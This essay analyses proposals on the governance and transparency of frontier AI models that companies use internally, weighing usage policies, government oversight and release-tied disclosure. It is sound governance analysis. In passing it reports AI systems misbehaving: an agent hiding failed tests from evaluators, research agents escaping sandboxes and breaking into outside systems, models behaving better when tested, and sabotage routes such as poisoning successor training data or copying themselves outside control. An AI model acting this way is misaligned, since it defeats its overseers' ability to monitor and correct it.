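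Stix and colleagues include the policy among their measures against loss of control, and its disclosure among their measures against concentrated power. This makes sense because an undisclosed policy can keep a misaligned model away from training code but does little to restrain the people who control the company.

### Fewer users, fewer witnesses

The primer's sample policy gives full access to a few trusted people, which looks a lot like the start of its coup scenario. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could misuse the systems, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice misuse.

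A simple calculation shows the trade-off. If each of *n* users would independently report a serious abuse with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With *p* at 5%, the chance is about 23% for five users and 87% for 40. If each user also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of seriously misusing the model, the same formula gives a 0.5% chance that someone does with five users and about 4% with 40. These probabilities are invented, and the assumption of independence fails in the worst case, because an executive planning a coup would pick people who were unlikely to talk.

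But people can know how a company uses a model without being able to use it. Auditors could read the logs without access to the model, and a company could show the policy to its whole staff. An engineer who knew that only 12 people were supposed to have the unfiltered version might notice a thirteenth. Stix and colleagues would share the policy only with staff who have access to the model, which leaves out many potential witnesses. They propose an anonymous reporting channel run by an independent third party, with penalties for retaliation, but employees can't use it to report breaches of a policy they haven't seen.

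Sharing the policy more widely within a company seems feasible. Anthropic publishes a redacted version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* and gives the full version to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In April 2026, it also let its technical employees read passages it had removed from the public version of a risk report.

### Rules for the people at the top

Leaders may exempt themselves, and the companies' existing arrangements leave them plenty of room to do so. Anthropic writes in *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety targets, that its Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal deployment before an alignment audit is complete. Anthropic had to finish the audit within a reasonable time and examine such decisions in its Risk Reports. It retired the goal containing this rule in October 2026. It was unclear which internal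 body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

Some exceptions to a usage policy are sensible, for instance when a company needs its best model to investigate a security breach, but secret exceptions are dangerous. The policy could reduce this danger by stating that it applies to executives, and by requiring the company to record every exception and report it to everyone who received the policy. The primer doesn't include such a rule, although its argument about coups seems to support one.

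Technical controls designed only for a misbehaving model may not help much against a dishonest user. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model can pause a session and alert the user, who may resume it if they judge the alarm to be false. That works well if the user is honest. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues suggest reporting whether models refuse clearly harmful instructions even from authorised staff. A helpful-only version won't refuse, so they also suggest reporting how many people can use one.

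### Attackers and rivals

A spy could use a detailed policy to learn which employees to bribe or threaten, and a competitor could learn which research tasks the company has automated. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend putting access rules and other defences against insiders in a confidential annex for regulators. They point out that, for the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into their systems.

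Apollo Research adds that a misbehaving AI system might get hold of such information. The research agent in the example needs the rules on what it may do, but not the details of how monitoring would catch it breaking them. A company could keep those details in a separate document.

This is a good case against publishing everything, which Stix and colleagues don't propose, but a weaker one against publishing how many people have each kind of access. A thief would gain little from learning that 12 unnamed employees can use an unfiltered model, while a sudden fall from 300 users to five would interest a journalist or a legislator. Delaney and colleagues would keep even these counts confidential, which seems too cautious.

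### What companies have published

No frontier developer appears to have published a usage policy of this kind by December 2026. Delaney and colleagues said in April that their proposals on insiders went beyond current industry practice. They ask for the criteria for who can query a model, retrain it or access its weights, and roughly how many employees and contractors can do each. For AI systems, they ask whether a model can run commands, have its code merged without human review or expand its own access.

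OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is probably the nearest thing to a published set of rules. OpenAI limits access to unreleased models to authorised personnel, reviews that access regularly, and rate-limits and monitors use. It also screens and trains its staff. But it doesn't specify who the authorised personnel are, how many there are, or what they may use the models for.

In survey results from November 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025), two companies said they gave staff access to helpful-only models for a limited time, and only if they applied with a legitimate research need. One of the two said it also kept logs of all internal use for at least 30 days. One of the companies surveyed said it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment.

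Anthropic's published roadmap includes the goal of preventing dangerous use of its models "within Anthropic itself". By 1 January 2027, the company aims to have made progress on its "eyes on everything" system, which would monitor both human and AI insiders. These plans cover detecting abuse but do not specify who may use which model.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was using it "heavily" for coding and agentic work, and quotes Anthropic as calling it one of many exploratory versions it never intended to release. This is the closest known case to the primer's prediction of a leading model that never leaves its developer, although Mowshowitz notes that it scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index. A usage policy for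 Model 2 would also specify which employees and agents may direct it and what they may not ask it to do.

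## What would governments be told, and what could they do with it?

A usage policy shows who may direct a model and for what purposes. An agency would also want to know what the model can do and how the company would contain it in an emergency. The primer's last two recommendations, targeted transparency and disaster resilience plans, cover this. Targeted transparency would give a selected government agency documents on internal systems that matter to national security. Disaster resilience plans would specify in advance what the company and the government do if something goes wrong.

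### The agency's file

Stix and colleagues would have the oversight board send the file, not the engineers who built the system or the executives who want to use it. At a minimum, they would include the following:

| Document | What an agency could learn | When it would be ready |
|---|---|---|
| System card | What the system can do and what safety work the company has done on it | Before staff get access |
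| Test results and safeguards | Which dangerous capabilities the system showed, and what the company did about them | Before the board decides |
| Usage policy | Which staff and AI systems may use it, and for what | When the board approves the system |
| Oversight framework | Who makes the decisions and how the company enforces them | Before the first system goes through the process |
| Safety case | Why the company thinks the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the job it will do | Before staff get access |
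| Disaster resilience plan | Who does what in an emergency | Before any emergency, written jointly with the government |

Under the primer's plan, the coding agent in the earlier example would have one system card in February, when 40 engineers start using it, and presumably another in June, when it goes on sale. The two cards could differ a lot, because the February agent can change the company's own software.

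A safety case goes further than a system card because it has to make an argument. The agent's system card might report that it hid a failed test in 3 of 200 trials. The safety case would have to explain why the agent still can't cause a catastrophe, perhaps because a person reviews every change it makes and it has no access to the code that trains new models. An official who knows little about AI could at least ask whether a person really reviews every change.

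Under the primer, the company would usually decide when a system matters enough to national security for an agency to see the file. Stix and colleagues write that companies "could choose to share" their test results in such cases. But an agency that has seen nothing can't tell when to ask. It would be safer to send the agency a system card for every system the scheme covers and let officials request the rest of the file.

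### From reader to veto

In the mildest version of the plan, the agency only learns what the most capable internal systems can do and prepares for the consequences, for instance by warning hospitals and power companies to fix their software before a model that is very good at hacking becomes widely available. When the stakes are high, Stix and colleagues would let the agency "vet and veto" certain decisions. If officials eventually took over the seats on the oversight board, the government would decide whether a company may use its own model.

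The primer's timing works better for an agency that only reads the information than for one that can veto internal deployment. Stix and colleagues say at one point that system cards should go out ahead of internal use, but in their step-by-step outline the board shares information only after the team has switched on access. If the agency then took three weeks to study the coding agent's file before vetoing it, the agent would already have been writing code for three weeks, and engineers might have to find and undo its work. An agency with a veto would need to receive the file before access is switched on. It would also need a deadline for replying, since otherwise a slow agency could block a model simply by not answering.

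It is also unclear what would make a company obey the veto. Without a law, it would depend on an agreement that the company could presumably leave.

The power to approve systems also gives officials a reason to play down incidents, because they share the blame if a system they approved causes harm. Officials who only read the file don't have this incentive. A government that wanted both a veto and honest investigations would do better to assign them to different agencies.

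### When a claim in the safety case fails

Stix and colleagues want companies, governments, outside experts and national AI institutes to write the disaster resilience plan together, setting out who has which powers and where they could stop a problem from spreading. A government agency would hold the plan. After an incident, it would investigate the cause and could request remedies.

In the primer, anything that disproves the safety case, or weakens a claim in it, counts as an incident and triggers the plan. Suppose the coding agent's safety case relies on a person reviewing every change, but a faulty setting lets the agent merge a change without review. Even if the change is harmless, the company has had an incident, because the claim that a person reviews every change was false.

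This definition usefully includes near misses. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. If a safety case had relied on that isolation, the first message between two agents would have counted as an incident, months before they broke into anything. But OpenAI's monitoring missed the messages, and no plan can start until somebody notices that a claim has failed.

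The definition, read literally, is also too sensitive. A long safety case might contain dozens of claims, and if every slightly weakened claim set off an emergency response, people would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. A workable plan would need levels of response, from an email to the agency up to a shutdown of the data centre. It should also name the person who can order the shutdown, since work at OpenAI continued for hours after the sandbox escape in September 2026.

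A company without a safety case has made no safety-case claims that an internal system could violate, and OpenAI still called full safety cases an aspiration that month. Companies could start with a short list of things that must always be true of an internal system and treat any exception as an incident. In *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security*, Apollo Research has separately proposed a national regime for AI incidents, based partly on practice in nuclear power, aviation and biosafety.

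#### The whistleblower channel

Almost everything in the agency's file comes from the company. A company could hide an executive's private use of a model by leaving it out of the usage policy and the logs, and the file would still look complete. Employees might be the only people who could contradict the file.

Reports made through the anonymous channel the primer proposes would go to the oversight board and, where necessary, to government agencies. Stix and colleagues would also protect outside testers and anyone the board brings in to check documents, provided they keep to the law and to their agreements with the company. They are right to warn against relying on whistleblowers alone, because a report requires someone who knows what is happening and is willing to risk their career. The channel is most useful for checking the other documents.

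### What companies would get in return

Stix and colleagues suggest that governments offer companies benefits in exchange for their cooperation. A government could help guard data centres, assess threats against them and respond first to their emergencies. It could also offer secure supplies of energy, land, faster permits and exemptions from some regulations. Companies had already asked for several of these. Anthropic wanted 50 gigawatts of additional power for AI by 2027 and faster security clearances for its staff. OpenAI had proposed "voluntary partnerships" with the US government and wanted to keep the ability to train models on copyrighted material.

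The offer of security makes the most sense, because a government can't tailor its protection to a model without knowing that the model exists and what it can do. A model that could automate weapons research needs stronger protection than one that formats spreadsheets.

The offer of energy is harder to reconcile with the rest of the primer. More power allows more computing, which could speed up the research that worries Apollo if researchers are short of computing for experiments. An exemption from regulation could also remove a protection unrelated to AI, such as a limit on pollution from a data centre's generators.

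Trading government support for information about internal models also requires companies to expect no support if they refuse. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with the heads of leading AI companies. He also supported a rapid expansion of data centres despite local opposition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A company that expects this support anyway has little reason to share that information in return.

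### Why the public would hear so little

Stix and colleagues would tell the public so little mainly because they fear a race. If a company announced that its internal model was a year ahead of everyone else's, rivals might skip safety tests to catch up, and foreign governments might try harder to steal the model.

That is a good reason to be careful with information about capabilities, but it hardly applies to information about safeguards. Learning that a company monitors all its agents doesn't help a rival move faster, and the rival might even feel able to slow down. One of Anthropic's conditional promises to delay a model depends on knowing how well its competitors protect theirs. Secrecy about capabilities can intensify a race too, if each company assumes the worst about what the others have.

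Apollo later wrote an op-ed for TIME with Yoshua Bengio, titled *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*. Apollo says it breaks internal deployment down into accessible mitigations, with a particular focus on transparency. The title suggests that ignorance is the danger, but under the primer's proposals almost none of TIME's readers would be given information about internal deployment.

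Others have argued for telling the public more. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* suggests that when capabilities are advancing quickly, transparency may be the only way for outsiders to know whether companies are responding adequately. It quotes Bengio as saying "we need more transparency in managing AI risks". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related point that people should not accept AI outputs on institutional faith alone when evidence could be checked.

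Under the primer's plan, the public would have to trust the agency as well as the company. A compromise would be to publish the safeguards, the number of incidents and the fact that an agency had reviewed a system, while keeping detailed test results confidential.

### Ebola, pesticides and test reactors

The American safety rules that Stix and colleagues drew on vary widely, and those on biological agents are among the strictest. A laboratory that wants to keep ebolavirus must submit a security plan, a biosafety plan and an incident response plan as part of its registration, and the Attorney General carries out a security risk assessment, whether or not the laboratory ever intends to sell anything.

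The chemical rules support the primer less than its main text implies. Stix and colleagues write that the Environmental Protection Agency oversees research on new chemicals, but explain in a footnote that a manufacturer making small quantities solely for research doesn't have to notify the agency. The manufacturer must still review what it knows about the health risks and warn everyone who may come into contact with the substance, including its own employees. It must notify the agency once the quantities are no longer small or it uses the substance commercially for anything other than research.

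So for pure research, the chemical rules are a precedent for telling staff about a model's dangers, not for telling the government. They also require less testing than the primer recommends. The manufacturer already has most of the health data on the regulators' list or has received it from a supplier, while an AI company would have to run new tests on every system. But a coding agent that writes software for customer products is no longer only a research subject, so by analogy the company would have to notify the government about it.

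The closest precedent is the test reactor, which the paper covers in its appendix. This is a nuclear reactor used for research rather than for selling power, much as an internal model might be used only to help with AI research. Its operator still needs a construction permit and then an operating licence, with a safety analysis for each, and must report incidents and admit inspectors once the reactor is running. Stix and colleagues find that the rules are largely the same as for commercial reactors. They left the case out of the main text because a reactor accident usually does more localised harm than a toxic chemical in the air or water. But if governments license research reactors, whose accidents mostly do local harm, they have at least as much reason to examine internal AI models, whose accidents might do wider harm.

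The appendix also covers experimental aircraft. Before a test flight, a manufacturer must convince the Federal Aviation Administration that the flight won't endanger the public, and tell it where the plane will fly and for roughly how long. The agency's certificate covers only the stated purpose and area, and the plane may not fly over densely populated places. OpenAI similarly requires a research model to stay in a sandbox until it passes a review, but OpenAI itself decides when the model may leave.

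#### Where the analogy fails

These cases support the primer's basic claim that danger can begin well before a sale. A virus can escape from a laboratory that has no customers, and the people living nearby never agreed to the risk. People whose computers an internal AI system might attack haven't agreed to that risk either.

But the regimes are compulsory, and a laboratory that keeps ebolavirus without registering breaks the law. The primer recommends only voluntary cooperation, so a company that ignored it might break its own promises but no law. Some laws have since begun to require reports about internal use.

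Things that inspectors can count are also easier to regulate. A chemical manufacturer can state how many kilograms it will make and how many people it will expose, and an inspector can check. Some comparable figures exist for AI, such as how many employees have access to a model, how many copies are running and how much computing power they use. But a small quantity of a chemical can usually do only limited harm, while one copy of a model's weights can become thousands of running copies in an afternoon. A company can also give a model new permissions overnight without changing any number an inspector would see.

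A pesticide also stays the same throughout its test season, whereas an AI system may change every week and may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. For ebolavirus, regulators can rely on a list of agents already known to be dangerous, but for a new AI system they would have to rely on tests that the system might be able to manipulate. That is a reason to ask for continuing information, as the primer does, instead of a one-off permit.

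### What governments received in 2026

In 2026 the US government seems to have found it easier to get access to models than to documents about how companies used them. In May, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directions and the administration's AI plan. OpenAI and Anthropic were already taking part, so the government had access to unreleased models from five companies, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

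By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. ExecutiveGov reports that developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Such access is better than the primer's file for judging a model's capabilities, because officials can test the model themselves rather than trust the company's account. But testing a model doesn't show officials which employees are using it, whether it can change training code, or who in the company could stop it.

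The arrangements are also tied to release. In June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary 30-day review window in which national security agencies could get early access to the models most capable of hacking. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). If a company's staff start using a model two months before release and the agencies get it 30 days before, the staff will already have had it for a month. For a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company never meant to release, the review might never happen.

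On 3 August the White House finalised a framework for the tests, which covers models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Withholding the framework goes further than the primer, which would keep test results from the public but suggests that people might benefit from an outline of the rules.

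The September accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, comes closer to the primer in one respect, because it concerns how companies govern themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to "robust internal controls" and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company also agreed to set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The committee resembles the primer's oversight board, but it consists of the company's own directors, and it receives reports that, under the primer's proposal, would also go to an agency. Trump said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". By November his administration had not said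 how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests the most advanced models, but its access has depended partly on the US government. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release, but dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

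None of these announced arrangements is known to give a government the usage policies, oversight frameworks or safety cases that the primer lists. Governments got some of the information Apollo wanted them to have, mostly about dangerous capabilities, but later than Apollo wanted.

### Could a government handle the information?

#### Leaks

A file on a company's strongest model would interest foreign spies, and each additional reader would give them another person to bribe or hack. Governments lose secrets too. The primer's file contains documents but no model weights, so a thief would learn what the model can do without getting the model itself. The usage policy is the most sensitive document in the file.

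To reduce the detail shared, Apollo Research proposes in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* that "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities that add up to a dangerous one, be sorted into zones. A company might tell the British and American institutes that a model had moved from one zone to the next in hacking, for example, without explaining how it trained the model or handing over the test questions. Officials would know to prepare, and a leak would give a competitor little to copy. But a zone is the company's own summary, so the agency would need a right to examine the evidence behind it.

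#### Too few experts

The American centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If one specialist cost $400,000 a year, including computing and overheads, the budget would pay for 25. They would have to cover at least five companies, each with several internal models that change constantly. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reports that the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency had no visible role in a White House task force on AI security.

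The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of getting it, and a successor resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

A small agency could still make good use of detailed documents. Checking a safety case takes fewer people than writing one, and the centre's 40 completed evaluations suggest that its staff were productive. Governments can also hire more people. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so at least one of the companies it examines apparently wants it to be more capable. Until the centre has more staff, sending more documents to the same few people could mean that nobody reads them properly, and a company could then claim that the government had seen everything and raised no objection.

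#### Informal pressure

Voluntary information-sharing may not stay voluntary. The administration's request about the British institute was not a law, but companies had reason to worry about ignoring it. The Straits Times describes the reversal as letting them share models with Britain "without running afoul of" the administration. The primer's incentives could increase this pressure. A government that provides energy and fast permits in return for cooperation can also take them away, perhaps over a disagreement unrelated to safety.

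The same dependence is one of the few things that could keep companies in a voluntary plan, since a company that stopped sending its files would have something to lose. The remedy is to write down the terms, including what the agency may ask for, what it may do with the answers and how a company can appeal. A formal power with limits is easier to challenge than a phone call from the White House. Companies would lose some flexibility, but they would know what they had agreed to.

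#### A government that misuses what it knows

In the primer's coup scenario, the plotters mostly work inside a company and the government is the victim. But leaders in office can also use AI to escape the checks on their power. If they had a file showing which internal model is best at persuasion or hacking, and who controls it, they would know which model to seek and whom to approach.

Stix and colleagues' plan would bring a few executives and a few security officials closer together, the people best placed to jointly misuse human-level AI. They discuss this risk only briefly. They note that companies could merge with government projects or come under partial state control, and say that many of their concerns would remain. They also expect governments to see human-level AI as a project of national interest that may deserve military resources.

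The American centre shows how quickly an expert body can be brought closer to political leaders. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or soften the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think the centre could gain more influence from the connection, and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and more influence would make altered findings more harmful.

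Sending the file to more than one recipient would be better than keeping governments ignorant, because a government that knows nothing can't stop a company from building up the same power. If a legislative committee and an independent regulator received the file as well as a security agency, a president who wanted to misuse it would face political opponents who had read it too. A foreign institute could also receive it, and Stix and colleagues suggest exploring mutual agreements through the international network of AI safety institutes. Each extra recipient adds some risk of a leak, but that risk seems worth taking for facts such as the number of people with unrestricted access to a company's best model.

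## How do these recommendations compare with transparency tied to public release?

Under the primer's plan, most people who received a company's safety information would have to keep it confidential. Under release-focused transparency, anyone can read the disclosures, but a company doesn't have to publish them until it releases a model.

An early example of transparency tied to public release is the set of voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made to the White House in July 2023. They promised to publish a report on each significant new model they released, covering its capabilities, limitations and safety tests. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models. So the companies recognized that a model could be dangerous before release, but they promised public reports only on released models.

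Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a two-page outline from July 2025, would make such reporting a legal requirement. A covered company would have to publish its safety framework and name an officer responsible for it. It would also have to publish a system card when it deployed a new model or gave an existing one a substantial new capability, and certify publicly that it was following its framework. Lying about compliance would be illegal. An attorney general could seek fines for material violations, though companies would have 30 days to correct them.

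Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), the post that introduced the outline, suggests limiting the law to the largest developers. Its example cutoffs are about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending.

The outline never defines "deployment", but Anthropic probably meant public release, so a system card would be due when a model is released. Anthropic wrote that disclosure would keep people informed about "the AI models deployed today", and it cited what leading companies already did when releasing models. If "deployment" included internal use, a company would have to publish the card on the day its staff got access, which is more than Stix and colleagues ask for.

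### Why wait for release?

A release is public, so if a model goes on sale on Tuesday and its system card appears on Friday, anyone can show that the company published the card late. But outsiders can't tell when engineers began using an internal model, and even the company may struggle to name a date.

Released models also change less often than internal ones. Kwon and Casper point out that customers need new versions to work with what they have already built, which pushes companies to keep their products stable. Companies have no similarly natural point at which to describe an internal system.

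The best argument for tying transparency to public release is that outsiders can test the company's claims. If a system card reports that a model is little help with hacking, and a researcher gets a working attack out of it in an afternoon, the company has to explain the discrepancy. Kwon and Casper say that companies often respond to public scrutiny with meaningful improvements. A confidential file might have a dozen readers, and few of them could check it for mistakes by trying the model.

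Public testing is limited to the version on sale. Outsiders can't test the version without refusals or repeat tests that the company ran months earlier. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, argues that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing that their research models had broken into other organisations' systems, but adds that nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified what happened. That is slightly overstated, since Hugging Face noticed its own intruder. However, Hugging Face didn't say whose agent it was, and a system card published at release would not have helped it do so.

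Release-focused rules also require little of companies. The leading ones already write most of the documents these rules would require. Anthropic wants the rules to stay flexible because evaluation methods go out of date within months, and a law that prescribed particular tests might soon require obsolete ones. Axios (2025) described this kind of transparency as a light-touch approach to policy. The primer would require more, because a company would also have to bring in outside specialists and wait for a board to decide.

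Anthropic's proposed rules are less demanding than the primer's voluntary ones, but they would be compulsory. Anthropic argued that a law would stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It loosened that promise in February 2026, and could weaken a voluntary promise to publish system cards in the same way.

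Making false statements illegal would also help employees who report them. Existing whistleblower laws often protect people who report lawbreaking, but breaking a voluntary promise usually isn't illegal. Under Anthropic's proposal, an engineer who reported that their company had lied about its safety tests would be reporting lawbreaking.

The table sets this proposal beside the primer.

| | The primer | Anthropic's 2025 proposal |
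|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Staff are about to start using a system, or its abilities or uses change | The company releases a model or adds a substantial new capability |
| Systems covered | Highly advanced systems with broad capabilities, released or not | The largest developers' most capable models, with a system card for each one released |
| Recipients | Staff with access, a chosen agency if national security is at stake, and an outline for the public | Everyone |
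| Content | Up to six documents, from a system card to a disaster plan | Safety framework, system card and statement of compliance, with redactions |
| Who checks | Outside testers, the oversight board and the agency | Anyone who can use the model, and an attorney general |
| If the company doesn't comply | It may lose government support | It may face fines |
| If the model is never released | The same disclosures, for as long as the company uses it | No system card |

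### One model over seven months

Suppose a model finishes training in month 0. The whole company uses it from month 1, and it helps to train its successor from month 3. The company releases it in month 7, or never. Suppose also that the model matters to national security and that the company does everything the relevant plan requires.

| | Under the primer | Under release-focused rules |
|---|---|---|
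| Month 0: training ends | Staff and the agency know the company's general rules. The public has an outline of them. | Everyone can read the safety framework. Nobody has to hear about this model. |
| Month 1: company-wide use | Staff get the system card and usage policy. The agency also gets the test results and safety case. The public learns nothing about the model. | Staff know what they notice and what the company chooses to tell them. The agency and the public know nothing about the model. |
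| Month 3: work on the successor | Staff and the agency get a revised policy covering the new use. The public still knows nothing about the model. | No change. |
| Month 7: release | Staff and the agency get an updated card. The public gets whatever the company publishes at release. | Everyone gets the system card and can test the model. |
| Month 7: no release | Staff and the agency keep getting updates. The public knows nothing about the model. | Still no change. |

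Under release-focused rules, an engineer might discover in month 1 that the model is very good at finding bugs. But the company wouldn't have to disclose that the model had hidden failed tests from its evaluators, which the engineer would want to know before trusting it with anything important.

The third month matters most because a hidden flaw could then carry over into the next model. The primer would require the board's approval for this new use, while release-focused rules would let the company go ahead without telling anyone.

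Suppose that in month 8 an outside researcher finds that the released model deceives its users. The company can withdraw it within a day, but by then the model has spent five months working on its successor. A 30-day right to cure makes sense for a missing document, but 30 days isn't long enough to find out what a deceptive model did to five months of its successor's training.

However, six months between company-wide use and release is long by 2026 standards. With a gap of about two months, like Anthropic's for much of the year, the model in the example would go on sale in month 3, just as it started work on its successor, and rules tied to release would apply only slightly late.

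A shorter gap doesn't help with a model that never goes on sale. Its successor might go on sale, but Anthropic's list of what a system card should summarise doesn't include which other models helped with the training. Millions of people could therefore use the successor without learning that an unreleased model had helped train it.

System cards could cover internal deployment with little extra effort. They could say when staff first got access to the model, what they used it for and what went wrong, and give the same history for any unreleased model that did much of the work of developing it. This would be only a partial remedy, because the public would still learn about internal use late.

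### Telling the public earlier

Six months before the primer appeared, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) that AI companies make early disclosures to the public. Ball was a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, and Kokotajlo had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI. They had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had just vetoed, but they agreed that the public knew far too little about what AI companies were building.

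Under their first measure, the public would learn when a company first observed that a model had reached a major new capability, as defined in the company's own safety plan. The company would disclose the capability but not how it was achieved. The announcement could go through the government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) without naming the company.

Ball and Kokotajlo also wanted companies to publish redacted safety cases for their internal models. Scientists and the public would read them and point out mistakes, but no regulator would have to approve them. The other two measures were publishing the goals and principles that companies train their models to follow, and protecting whistleblowers.

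In the example, the public might hear about the model's abilities in month 0 or 1, much earlier than under Anthropic's proposal, and would get far more than the outline in the primer. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted this because they feared that only AI companies and "the upper echelon of the American government" would know about systems that could change the world. They called such an imbalance of power inconsistent with a republican form of government.

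That objection is awkward for Apollo, because targeted transparency could produce exactly this situation if it worked as planned. Stix and colleagues would reply that public announcements could set off a race. Leaving out the company's name and methods reduces that danger, since rivals would learn only that some company had made the advance. But there are so few frontier developers that the others could probably guess which one it was. An anonymous notice might even make a race more likely if each of them concluded that it was behind.

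The trigger also depends on a safety plan that each company writes for itself, so a company that set its thresholds high or described them vaguely would have less to announce. The primer's tripwires have the same weakness, but under its proposal a board of outside experts would at least see results that fell just short of a threshold.

METR took a middle position in its January 2025 essay. It compared a dangerous AI capability to a newly discovered software flaw, which a responsible researcher doesn't necessarily announce immediately. METR accepted that secrecy about a model can provide some security but wanted companies' published policies to explain how they would disclose dangerous capabilities.

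METR also gave an example of when people do need to know about the capability itself. Image generators without safeguards can produce realistic pictures of almost anything, and people who know this can be suspicious of a shocking photograph and are harder to fool. This suggests that a company should announce a capability quickly when knowing about it helps people protect themselves, and can wait when the knowledge would mostly help attackers.

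### Telling the government earlier, by law

*Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (Acharya and Delaney, 2025) is closer to the primer. It recommends that the US government see more of what happens inside AI companies, mainly through expanded evaluations, and use its intelligence services to help protect them. Delaney later led the work on risk reporting that relates to usage policies.

Their main concerns are theft, sabotage, and models that turn out to be untrustworthy without anyone interfering. A companion article, *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), explains that a thief who waits for a model's release before stealing it gets it months late. The article also mentions that a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025, which shows that a company can lose control over who uses a model it intended only for internal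 use.

Acharya and Delaney go further than the primer, writing that the government "must require" more transparency about the most capable internal systems and how companies use and protect them. They also want CAISI to test models earlier in development. In the example, the agency would then learn about the model around month 1, even if the company did not want to cooperate.

Apollo Research argues that the burden need not be large, and notes that at least one leading company had called for mandatory disclosures. That company is presumably Anthropic, which had published its proposal the month before. But Anthropic had called for system cards at release, so its support doesn't show that companies would accept a duty to report on internal models.

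Acharya and Delaney also see an advantage in the months before release, which they call an "adaptation buffer". Security firms could use a new model during this period, up to six months in the example, to find and fix software flaws before attackers can buy access to it. Release-focused rules don't require companies to tell outsiders that this time is available, so it may go unused. A company can voluntarily give the firms access, but each firm with access is another place the model could leak from.

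### Periodic risk reports

Anthropic has since gone beyond its own 2025 proposal by publishing Risk Reports on a schedule, whether or not it has a model to release. The first official report came out in February 2026, after a pilot in 2025, and the second in August.

According to Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, a Risk Report differs from a system card in covering the whole company, including models that only its staff use, rather than one newly released model. It covers security and other safeguards in more depth and gives an overall rating for each kind of catastrophic risk. It also distinguishes the risk Anthropic adds, given what other developers are already doing, from the risk there would be if every developer behaved as Anthropic does.

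In its February report, Anthropic wrote that it was deploying Opus 4.6 widely internally for research, model training and security, in some settings without a human operator. It described eight ways a model might sabotage an organisation that relied on it, including poisoning the training data of future models and setting up a lasting copy of itself inside the company, outside anyone's control. Anthropic rated the overall risk from sabotage "very low but not negligible".

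In August it raised that rating to "low". Axios reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, the rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons also got worse in retrospect, because Anthropic had discovered the eleven-month gap in its filters. A system card would be an odd place to report this gap, because it came from how the company ran its contractor platforms, not from a new product.

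The August report disclosed an unreleased Model 1 as well as Model 2. Zvi Mowshowitz describes Model 1 as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and says Anthropic didn't expect to deploy it widely even internally. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would not have required a system card for either model, since the company had no plans to release them.

#### Who checks a risk report?

Most readers can't test an internal model, so these reports depend more on reviewers than system cards do. For the pilot, Anthropic let its own technical staff and METR read everything it had removed from the public version, and asked METR whether the redactions were appropriate. Under its current policy, Anthropic tells readers where it has removed something, usually with a brief reason, and gives the full text to at least 200 employees.

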